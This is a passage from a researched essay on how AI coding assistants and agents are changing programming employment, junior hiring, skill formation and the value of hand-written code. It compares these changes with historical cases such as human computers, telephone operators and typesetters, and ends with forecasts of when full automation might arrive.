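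In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2 per cent had made large job cuts because of AI that was already in use, but 21 per cent had made them in anticipation of what AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor take the difference as a sign that executives believe exaggerated stories about AI. Even so, the people in the second group of firms lost their jobs because of what their managers expected from AI. If those expectations prove wrong, some firms will have to hire again.

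Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader reason for doubting that mass layoffs will come. They think AI reduces only the work of writing code, and firms will still need people to decide what to build and to deliver the result. Chen and Stratton's results partly support this view. Firms wrote much more code but did not finish much more work, because people still had to check the code.

By this argument, senior engineers' jobs are much safer than juniors'. Senior engineers already do most of the deciding and delivering, while firms hire juniors largely to work in the middle layer and learn the other two along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, and they planned a further essay on why individual careers could be rocky even if demand for engineers stays healthy. Their evidence on layoffs does not conflict with a 40 per cent fall in the hiring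 of junior engineers, because layoff notices do not cover graduates who were never hired.

### Agents since 2025

Most of this evidence predates the tools that programmers now use. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, two of Copilot's main rivals, launched versions for large firms. On a test of fixing real faults in existing programs, the best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 2023 and nearly 80 per cent by early 2026. According to Tech Times UK, GitHub reported in October 2026 that agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

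Chen and Stratton's records include agents but stop in March 2026, only a few months after the models improved sharply, when firms were still learning to use them. Automated review, which Anthropic's own engineers already rely on, could clear much of the queue that Chen and Stratton observed. Firms might then finish far more software with the same engineers, and their demand for programmers would depend on whether customers want that much more software.

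The payroll data show no sudden change up to June 2026. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations reached 15 per cent in the 32 months to July 2025, a little under half a point a month, and grew slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, by another 4 points. However, hiring takes time to react. At the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, it began to fall only about five months after a contract review.

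Agents can do more of a senior engineer's work than assistants can, so they may reduce demand for experienced programmers too, or make those programmers more valuable as the people who direct the agents. Software companies sell new tools through the same scheduled reviews, so researchers could use Raymond and Dillon's method to find out which is happening. They would compare firms whose reviews came soon after the agents launched with firms whose reviews came later. If agents are replacing experienced engineers, the firms with early reviews should be the first to hire fewer of them.

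## What writing code by hand is worth now

Programmers who kept their jobs now write much less of their code by hand, so employers may pay less for that skill. Writing code by hand could still help people learn to check what AI produces, and some people enjoy it.

### How much code people still write

AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code by April 2026, and engineers then approved it, according to Google (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the share as 50 per cent the previous autumn and 25 per cent in 2024. Google's engineers are almost certainly writing less by hand. The rising share does not prove this by itself, because AI could be adding code on top of what they write. But if they still wrote as much as in 2024, Google's total new code would have had to triple for their share to fall from 75 to 25 per cent. Agents raised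 the number of lines by only 30 per cent at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

The share is lower across the industry. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. According to Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, the survey put AI's share of new code at 47 per cent. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns that such figures measure different things. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, people estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42 per cent of their code in 2025, which would include code that a person wrote with a lot of help from AI.

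Developers also vary widely around the average in how much code they write by hand. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a European survey by the job site DevITJobs in which a small majority of respondents still wrote most of their code themselves, while 45 per cent wrote half or less and 16 per cent wrote less than a tenth. *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026) describes a whole company that has stopped doing so.

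Employers pay for whole jobs, so wage statistics don't show the value of writing code by hand separately. The closest measure is the pay of computer programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code. Their median pay in 2025 was 26 per cent below that of software developers, but that gap is older than AI assistants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay held steady in occupations exposed to AI, which is evidence against a collapse in the price of coding skill. However, employers who value the skill less may cut hiring before they cut pay.

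An experiment suggests why customers and employers might value the ability to write code by hand less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming, then asked them to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which they had to adapt. Among the chatbot users, those with better quiz scores built better pages. Among the agent users, quiz scores made no difference, because nearly everyone's page was good. A customer who wanted only a small finished page would have no reason to pay extra for a better programmer. An employer who let job applicants use agents on a task like this could not tell which were better programmers.

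An employer can ban AI from a hiring test, but someone then has to supervise applicants to enforce the ban. Supervised programming contests, which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines, still reward people who can program without help. It is unclear how many employers give applicants supervised tests without AI.

### Learning with AI help

In the DevITJobs survey, 82 per cent of programmers said the skill is still worth learning, although people who have already learned to code have a stake in the answer. Experiments test more directly what people lose when AI writes code for them.

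Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. All of them wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would supply a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, but not writing code.

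The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, which is much of a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the exercise and had to fix them alone. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so had little commercial reason to want this result.

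Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
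| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. The whole loss therefore came from people who handed the writing or debugging to AI. But they chose to work that way, and weaker or less interested programmers may be more likely to do so. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code and then questioned it. If that result held in a larger group, it would suggest that people can learn by studying code as well as by writing it.

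In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke objects to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The experiment does not support so broad a claim, because the AI users were not slower and the quiz tested only one library, immediately after their first half-hour with it. It was also hard to keep AI out of the comparison group. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the people meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite a stricter warning. Employers who give applicants take-home coding tests have the same problem.

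*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar gap among beginners. Its 55 students wrote three short C programs using either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89 per cent on the programs and the others 69. When the students answered questions about the work without seeing their code, the ChatGPT users scored 41 per cent and the others 53. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52, so the gap arose during the work rather than through faster forgetting. Some questions asked about details of the students' own code, so a low score may mean only that a student had not read it closely.

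Balepur and colleagues also tested how well the students understood the pages they had just built, and the agent users scored much lower than the chatbot users. In both groups, students who had done well on the first quiz understood their pages better. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better pages. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for that.

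### Finding errors in code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's work. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in the participants' own code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

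| Code being checked | Errors found | Average time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Each person worked in all three ways, so the differences come mostly from how well people knew the particular code rather than from their programming skill. The researchers planted four errors in each program a participant had written. On average, people found 3.5 in code they had written alone and 3.2 in code they had written with AI, or about one more missed error in every three programs. Using AI saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of checking. Many firms would accept that trade unless a missed error was expensive.

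Agents now write far longer programs than these, often with little human involvement, so a reviewer's position may be closer to the bottom row of the table, where general skill matters more. People who rated their own programming ability one step higher on a five-point scale took about 37 per cent less time to find each error. But the experiment cannot show whether they gained that ability by writing code.

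Not all the evidence shows that AI harms learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 participants. The average effect of AI on exam results was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so it could be slightly harmful or moderately helpful. Three of the ten studies let students use AI in the exam itself, so those exams measured something other than what the students had learned.

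Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a clear learning gain from AI outside programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the AI users asked it only to explain things. Those who had it do the work for them submitted much better essays than the other students, but that advantage was gone a week later.

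Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives most weight to experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of an AI tool, because people then cannot choose how much help they get. In the largest, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, then 17 per cent worse in an exam. Those whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Together, the experiments suggest that handing the work to AI harms learning more than simply using AI does. Fan concludes that AI's effect on a whole population's skills is still unknown.

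### Where future reviewers come from

Sonar reports that 96 per cent of developers do not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, though only 48 per cent say they always check it before saving it to a project. Firms therefore want people who can review code well, and many good reviewers learned by writing code as juniors. If juniors write less code, there may be fewer experienced reviewers later.

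Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes this argument about skilled office work in general. Today's experts built their judgement by working through problems unaided and learning from corrections to their mistakes. AI now does much of the routine work they practised on, so firms hire fewer juniors. Juniors who rely on AI can hand in the same work as those who do not, so employers cannot easily tell who is learning. Cutting junior jobs saves each firm money now, but if every firm does it, none of them will find enough senior staff to recruit later.

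The delay makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, half of them become senior engineers after ten years, and each senior works for another 20. The industry then has a steady 1,000 senior engineers. If it cuts junior hiring by 40 per cent, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years. After that, only 30 juniors become seniors each year instead of 50, and the total falls to 600 over the next 20 years. Even if firms hired more juniors as soon as the decline began, those juniors would need ten years to become seniors.

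This is a problem only if firms still need human reviewers by then. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR has measured, the need for human review could shrink faster than the supply of reviewers, and 600 senior engineers might be more than enough. A shortage would also raise reviewers' pay and attract more people to the work, as the shortage of programmers did in the 1980s.

Another reply is that people can train without doing production work. Airline pilots leave much of each flight to the autopilot, but practise flying by hand and handling emergencies in simulators. Schools teach arithmetic to children who will use calculators at work. Software firms could likewise have juniors write some code without AI as an exercise, while agents produce the code that goes to customers.

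Some evidence suggests that AI could help with such training. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that would not give complete solutions, or a tutor called AI Cosmos, which also withheld complete solutions but had a workbench where learners could run and debug their own code. The tutor's users learned the most, whether they had started with high or low scores. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show that the tutor is better than practising alone.

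Brookings accepts that such tutors can work but argues that few people use them. Commercial chatbots give people the answers they ask for, and a chatbot that refused would lose users to a competitor. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations, in which students asked for an answer or a piece of work, with little further discussion, in about 47 per cent of exchanges. However, most of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment chose to ask an ordinary chatbot for explanations. They knew they would take a test and that their pay depended on how well they did. Students may use the same tool more carefully when they expect to need the knowledge.

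The comparison with pilots is weaker on who pays for training. Aviation regulators require it, so no airline can save money by skipping it, but software firms have no such rule. A firm that pays juniors to practise may also lose them to a competitor once they are skilled. Exercises also can't teach everything, since, as Brookings points out, people learn how a particular organisation handles its clients and problems by working inside it. An exercise with a complete specification would not teach a junior to ask what the shop wants to do about products without a price.

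In a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries, three in ten said AI was already harming their career progress, and the reasons respondents gave included too few chances to learn by doing (Woollacott, 2026, *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*).

### Whether managing agents takes skill

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code, so the industry will end up with "fewer, more poorly paid jobs" and less reliable software. He was responding to Boris Cherny, who had described running five copies of Claude Code at once, with one testing software while another reorganised code and a third wrote documentation. Newport draws on Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that companies use technology to take skill away from workers and make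 them easier to control.

That prediction combines lower pay with fewer jobs, but the two need not occur together. If managing agents takes little skill, pay should fall, but there could still be more jobs, as there were for inventory clerks. Jobs would become scarcer only if demand for software grew too slowly to offset the labour saved. Kraft's similar forecast of 1977 has held up poorly so far.

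Other people expect design and judgement to become more valuable. One of Newport's readers replied that engineers who can run dozens of agents and still deliver reliable software will be in great demand and earn more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had let them do. About 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 per cent described doing work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can judge its own output, so people have to do the judging. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers report learning fewer new programming languages when they use AI, and the paper suggests they are getting better at designing software and directing agents instead. Most of these accounts come from people whose jobs depend on being good at the new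 work.

Employers' behaviour is better evidence, and so far it favours the second view. The firms that adopted Copilot became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired, which would be odd if the work had become easier. But Copilot was an assistant, and Newport is writing about agents. Balepur and colleagues' results partly support both views. Weaker programmers with an agent built pages as good as anyone's, as Newport would expect, but stronger programmers understood their pages better. Managing agents could become low-paid work if customers are content with software that nobody understands, but if mistakes are costly enough that somebody has to understand the code, the people who can will be worth more.

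### Coding for pleasure

A skill can lose its market value and still matter to the people who have it. In CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, Baquero divides programmers into craftsmen and "vibe coders", who describe what they want and rely on AI for the code. He warns that vibe coders who add little of their own may end up with an AI supervising them. Craftsmen also use AI, but the way carpenters use a power saw, to cut pieces they have already planned. He sees some value even in the tedium of typing, because programmers who have to type every line are more likely to leave out what the program does not need.

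Baquero's comparison with comptometer operators works best for speed, because employers paid for it in both cases until machines made it cheap. It works less well for what the work meant to the people who did it. Two programmers can solve the same problem in quite different ways, whereas all operators who added correctly got the same total. Old programs also stay in use long after most people have stopped learning their languages, as Baquero notes of COBOL, so employers may still pay for some of the skill because few people have it.

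In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, a former doctor who has written code for forty years, and claims not to be good at it, compares coding to painting and sees no reason to let an AI "steal my pleasure". Bergh and Vassar's students also felt less attached to work they had done with AI. Those who used ChatGPT regarded 45 per cent of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81 per cent for the others. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees avoid AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. Balepur and colleagues' students, however, preferred agents because they were quick and easy to use, even though the students knew they understood the code less well.

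The former doctor also worries about losing the skill. As a junior doctor, the author performed a lumbar puncture every couple of days for most of six months, but has not done one in the 45 years since and doubts they still could. An experienced programmer who hands the work to AI might lose the ability to code in the same way. The author expects worse for someone at the start of a career, because their skills would fade when they should be growing, and they would have less to teach the next generation.

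## Where the cases agree and where they differ

Machines took over work in every case so far, but the results ranged from the job disappearing to nearly three times as many people doing it for lower pay. In the table, "no record" means nobody seems to have measured the outcome.

| Case | What the machine took | Expert or inexpert tasks | Employment | Pay | Time | Where the workers went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
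| Human computers | Arithmetic | Nearly the whole job for adders, inexpert for planners | Ended | No usable record | 20 to 30 years | A few into programming or engineering; no record of the rest |
| Comptometer operators | Fast adding | Expert | Ended | No record | About 20 years | No record |
| Office clerks | Routine records and sums | Mixed | Share of all jobs rose until 1980, then fell to its 1950 level | Graduates gained on non-graduates | About 25 years of growth, then 40 of decline | In the first offices most stayed; under 2% moved to computer jobs |
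| Bookkeeping clerks | Entering and adding figures | Inexpert | −32% | +39% | 38 years | No record |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing | Expert | +175% | −13% | 38 years | No record |
| Programmers after compilers | Writing machine instructions | Disputed | Grew for decades | Rising fast by 1967 | About a year at many centres | Probably stayed; no count |
| Arithmetic in schools | Written calculation | Expert for a child | Not a job | Not a job | 50 years so far | Schools still teach it |
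| Programmers since 2023 | Writing, testing and explaining code | Expert for juniors, inexpert for seniors | Total still rising; large firms hire fewer juniors | Little change in base pay | 3 years so far | Most kept their jobs; no record of juniors whom firms did not hire |

Jobs survived when people kept some tasks that the machine could not do, and ended when the machine had taken over nearly all of them. Most of these changes took decades. FORTRAN spread much faster, but its users were already programmers and needed only a short course.

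### The four predictions

Only the human computers and the comptometer operators match the prediction that programming will disappear. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) traces the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and finds that only one, the elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, and telegraph operators because a better technology replaced the telegraph. The census categories are broad, so a specialised job like human computing at Langley could disappear without eliminating a whole category. Even so, complete automation of an occupation was rare over those sixty years, despite the many new machines introduced.

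People have often mistaken partial automation for full automation. The 2013 Oxford study of jobs at risk from computers started from a list of 37 occupations, including accountants, that existing technology could supposedly automate in full. Three years later, Bessen noted that all 37 still existed. Programmers have heard similar forecasts every ten or fifteen years since 1959, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026). These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts about tools that do part of a job, but a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast about a machine that could do all of it.

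The prediction that displaced workers move up has the least evidence. Only a small minority of the Army's human computers became ENIAC's first programmers, and an even smaller share of clerks in Weinberg's offices moved to the computer unit. Programmers did much better after compilers arrived because their work stayed mostly the same apart from the machine code. Directing coding agents is more like switching to a compiler than like a clerk's move into programming, at least for someone who can already break a problem into steps and judge the result. A junior programmer who has not learned to do either is in a position closer to the clerk's.

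History supports the prediction that employment will grow, but usually only for a while. In Bessen's example of weaving, machines removed 98 per cent of the labour from each yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. If working hours stayed similar, weavers must have been producing more than fifty times as much cloth. In 2016 Bessen also found that full-time-equivalent employment of bank tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Ten years later, however, Fortune reported that cash machines had not increased the number of tellers in the long run. Clerical work as a whole also grew for a generation before its share of employment fell.

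The cases agree most closely on the fourth prediction, that writing code by hand will lose its market value. Employers stopped paying for fast adding, and most programmers stopped needing machine code, whether the number of jobs rose or fell. It is less clear whether writing code by hand will remain valuable as training, because almost no research on calculators covers children who never learned to calculate by hand.

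### What happened to the telephone operators

The table has the least information on where the workers went. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) provides this information for one group outside calculation, American telephone operators.

In the 1920s about 4 per cent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women in the workforce were telephone operators. They connected each call by hand at a switchboard, and for many it was a first job. Around 1920 AT&T began advising its local companies to install dial telephones and automatic switches, which let callers connect themselves. By 1940, 60 per cent of AT&T's exchanges were dial.

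Feigenbaum and Gross dated the change in each city from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Of roughly 3,000 cities, 332 had switched at least one exchange by 1940. The researchers concentrated on the smaller cities, where the company usually converted every subscriber at once, and made two comparisons using complete census records. To study women who came of age after the change, they compared successive groups of young women in the same city, allowing for trends in similar cities. They also compared each woman who was already an operator with a working woman of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, in both cities that switched and cities that did not. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace from one census to the next, so they used family trees from a genealogy website. Nobody has attempted a similar study of the human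 computers.

The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent soon after a city switched to dial service, and it never recovered. Those jobs had made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment. Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to have a job, and no more likely to have married or had children. Secretarial and restaurant work grew enough to employ them. Women aged 19 to 22 found work that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs.

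The women who already worked at the switchboards did worse. Ten years later they were much less likely to be operators. Some ran private switchboards for businesses, and some had left the workforce. Those still employed were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. The number of women harmed was modest, partly because operators seldom stayed long in the job.

In programming, the losses have so far fallen on newcomers. A telephone company needed few local operators once a city had dial phones, but a software firm still has plenty of work for its existing engineers. It can save money by leaving junior posts unfilled, as Weinberg's offices did.

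Even so, today's graduates are a poor match for the later groups of young women, who came out well. A girl who left school after her city switched had not trained as an operator and lost nothing by becoming a secretary. Someone who started a computing degree in 2021, when technology firms were hiring heavily, and graduated in 2025 had already spent years learning the skill, much as an experienced operator had. A school leaver who now chooses a different subject is a better match, and some seem to be doing so. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* reports that its author, who teaches in a computer science department, sees fewer students each year who want to learn to program.

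The telephone result also depended on other jobs growing nearby. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied are consistent with this, since employment of young workers rose in occupations less exposed to AI. But the records do not show whether the people in those jobs would otherwise have become programmers, or whether they earn as much.

### The typesetter as a rival model

Human computers lost their work to a machine, while typesetters lost theirs mainly to other people who had better machines. Some of the evidence on programmers fits the typesetters' history better.

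Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who set the type and pasted it up. The designer marked corrections, and the typesetters redid the page. Bessen explains that desktop publishing software let designers make the changes on their own screens, so it made sense for them to produce the finished page as well. The number of typesetters fell and the number of graphic designers rose. He described this pattern as "humans using machines to replace other humans" in an article for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

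Typesetting had seemed a secure trade. The International Typographical Union set the standards for the work through most of the twentieth century, but its strength depended on employers needing typesetters. *As the Ink Fades* (Brown, 2017), an interview with Michael Neuschatz, describes how the union lost its power as the work moved from the type shop to office workers' desks. WhatTheyThink, a printing-trade publication, reports that there were more than 4,000 American typesetting firms around 1990, just before the industry collapsed. Another of its articles reports that 70,000 people worked at the specialist shops that prepared type, images and plates for printers in 1987. It says that only 25,000 remained at a later, unspecified date, most of them doing different work.

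Typesetting changed in two stages. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne, photo-setting machines and typesetting computers sharply reduced the need for Australian compositors from the 1960s. Printing firms still owned those machines, but desktop publishing then let customers do without compositors. AI coding assistants resemble the first stage, since programmers use them themselves. Agents could bring on the second if, as Schmidt expects, managers and shop owners who used to send a request to a programmer and wait can now revise the program on their own.

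Designers also lost work to computers, but their profession survived. According to an online comment that Willison (2023) quoted, flyers, menus, price lists and wedding invitations were many designers' main source of income until desktop publishing let untrained staff make them.

In Bessen's wider results, occupations that used computers more have grown faster since 1980, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, and the net gain was only about 0.45 per cent a year. These are correlations, but they suggest that an occupation's growth depends a great deal on whether its own workers or others use the tool. Programmers took up AI coding tools early and use them heavily, which puts them in the designers' position for now.

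Junior engineers look more like typesetters. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, AI takes over a junior's expert task, writing working code, so starting pay should fall and more people might enter the job. In the early evidence, firms that adopted Copilot instead hired far fewer juniors, and base pay changed little. The reason may be that a senior engineer with an assistant can take over a junior's tasks. Autor and Thompson's framework excludes this because it assumes that employers can't split up a job, but Bessen's model allows one occupation to take work from another.

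### Four ways AI differs from earlier machines

A pocket calculator does the same few operations for as long as it works, but AI systems keep acquiring new abilities. Autor and Thompson attribute this difference to how the machines gain abilities. Until recently a programmer had to spell out every step, so nobody could automate tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a friend in a baby photograph. AI can learn such tasks from examples. A conventional medical program that weighs ten variables will never discover that an eleventh matters, but a modern system can find it in the data. Planning a career around what AI can't do this year is therefore risky. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine beat either one alone, but only for a short time.

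The computer is a better precedent for AI than the calculator because the range of work it could do kept widening. Computers handled payrolls in the 1950s, and by the 1980s they were taking over typing, planning and stock control. This precedent supports the historical comparison but weakens the case for optimism about jobs, because clerical work stopped growing at about the time that computers became cheap and useful for most of it.

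AI's errors are also harder to predict. A compiler given the same program makes the same mistake every time. DeLong lists the difficulty of verifying results among the ways coding agents differ from earlier tools. But programmers can check code more easily than most people can check what AI gives them. Developers made this point to Clive Thompson, who spoke to more than 70 of them for a New York Times Magazine article that Willison (2026) quotes.

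Unreliable machines have also replaced people before. JPL's human computers worked for years beside an IBM 704 less dependable than they were. Haldar recounts that assembly-language programmers asked how they could trust instructions they had not written, an objection that faded as compilers improved. Errors delayed both changes but did not stop them. A more useful precedent may be Gertrude Blanch's discovery at the Mathematical Tables Project that people using the same method tend to make the same mistakes. An AI model that reviews its own code could likewise miss its own mistakes, which is a reason to test the program against a separate statement of what the customer wants.

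The cases also differ in speed. The share of GitHub pull requests involving agents more than tripled within a year, whereas AT&T took about twenty years to convert 60 per cent of its exchanges, and Weinberg's companies spent nearly three years preparing for a single computer. If Weber is right that people adapt smoothly only to slow change, this is the most worrying difference.

However, a tool can spread faster than its effects. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied wrote much more code after adopting agents, with no measurable rise in finished work. The telephone study also shows that people can adjust to a sudden local change. Whole towns often switched to dial phones at once, and their young women still found work. Adjusting was easier because most industries in a town were not changing in the same way. Coding agents reach programmers everywhere at the same time, and similar tools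 reach many of the other offices where programmers might look for work.

Finally, some people whom computers displaced became programmers, and now AI is automating programming. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes this as a new phase in which digital systems increasingly build and maintain digital systems. Schieferdecker expects engineers to spend less time writing code by hand and more time specifying what a system should do, designing its structure and verifying that it works. AI agents already do some of this work too.

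Few people ever used this escape route, so its loss matters less than it might seem. People who would have become telephone operators became secretaries and waitresses instead, and their prospects depended on growth in ordinary jobs. A more serious worry is that AI could weaken many of those jobs too. Secretarial work was expanding in the 1920s, but language models can now do much of it.

### Two scenarios for human expertise

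Autor and Thompson consider what would happen if AI matched or surpassed people at every kind of mental work. In their hopeful scenario, people fail to imagine the jobs of the future, as they always have. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Government statisticians first recognised web designers in 1990 and data scientists in 2018. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and others which found that new work pays a premium because few people yet know how to do it. The research also found that government can create new work, for example through the building of factories during the Second World War.

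In the past, this kind of shift was gradual. If the old specialities' share of employment fell at a steady rate between 1940 and 2018, it shrank by about 1.2 per cent a year. A faster shift may be possible, but new work has never had to replace most existing work within a few years. The new jobs also tend to go to different people. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers, as the last column of the table would suggest.

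In their other scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply, so human labour loses its scarcity value. Some things would still be scarce, such as beachfront property and social esteem, but most people would have nothing to sell to pay for them. Workers now receive roughly 60 per cent of the value that industrial economies produce. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not survive if most citizens were seen as claimants rather than contributors, and they propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

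They are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work for a living, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. Some forecasters now think the second scenario could become technically possible before 2028.

### When full automation might come

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. The historical cases are evidence on the second question. They can't show when an AI that does everything will arrive, which matters more to a programmer than any of the cases. In the past, people who lost work to a machine could look for work that machines could not do. The formula for cheaper output likewise predicts growth only while people keep some share of the work.

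This may be why the history settles so few arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests' disagreements about AI and employment were mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as whether the economy corrects job losses without government help, and seldom about current facts. Only 37 per cent of the pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion about jobs were real contradictions.

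The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one of the most aggressive forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

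Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They then extended several recent trends. Extending the improvement in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill in choosing what to investigate, gave a date of July or September 2027. The other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to match the new estimate, gave February 2027.

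The forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, so it was wrong about something, and they had not worked out what. The model had been too cautious, however. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a leading company would choose over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

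In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo debates Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI that improves AI research would set off a runaway loop even if computing power and data stayed fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not that this loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate.

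Erdil's view has also changed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he defended an estimate that all remote work would be automated in about thirty years, around the mid-2050s.

Even Erdil's date is early by the standards of the table. The clerical share of employment took about forty years to fall back from its peak. A graduate who becomes a junior programmer in 2027 and needs ten years to become a senior engineer would get there in 2037, three years before Erdil's median. On Kokotajlo's forecast, she might not have those ten years.

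Neither date marks the start of mass unemployment. In the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work, though he accepts that AI which improves itself could upset his expectation of gradual change. The history of telephone exchanges partly supports him, since 40 per cent of them still had no dial service twenty years after AT&T began recommending it. But AT&T had to install switching equipment in each exchange and a new telephone in every home, while a software company can give its whole staff a new model overnight.

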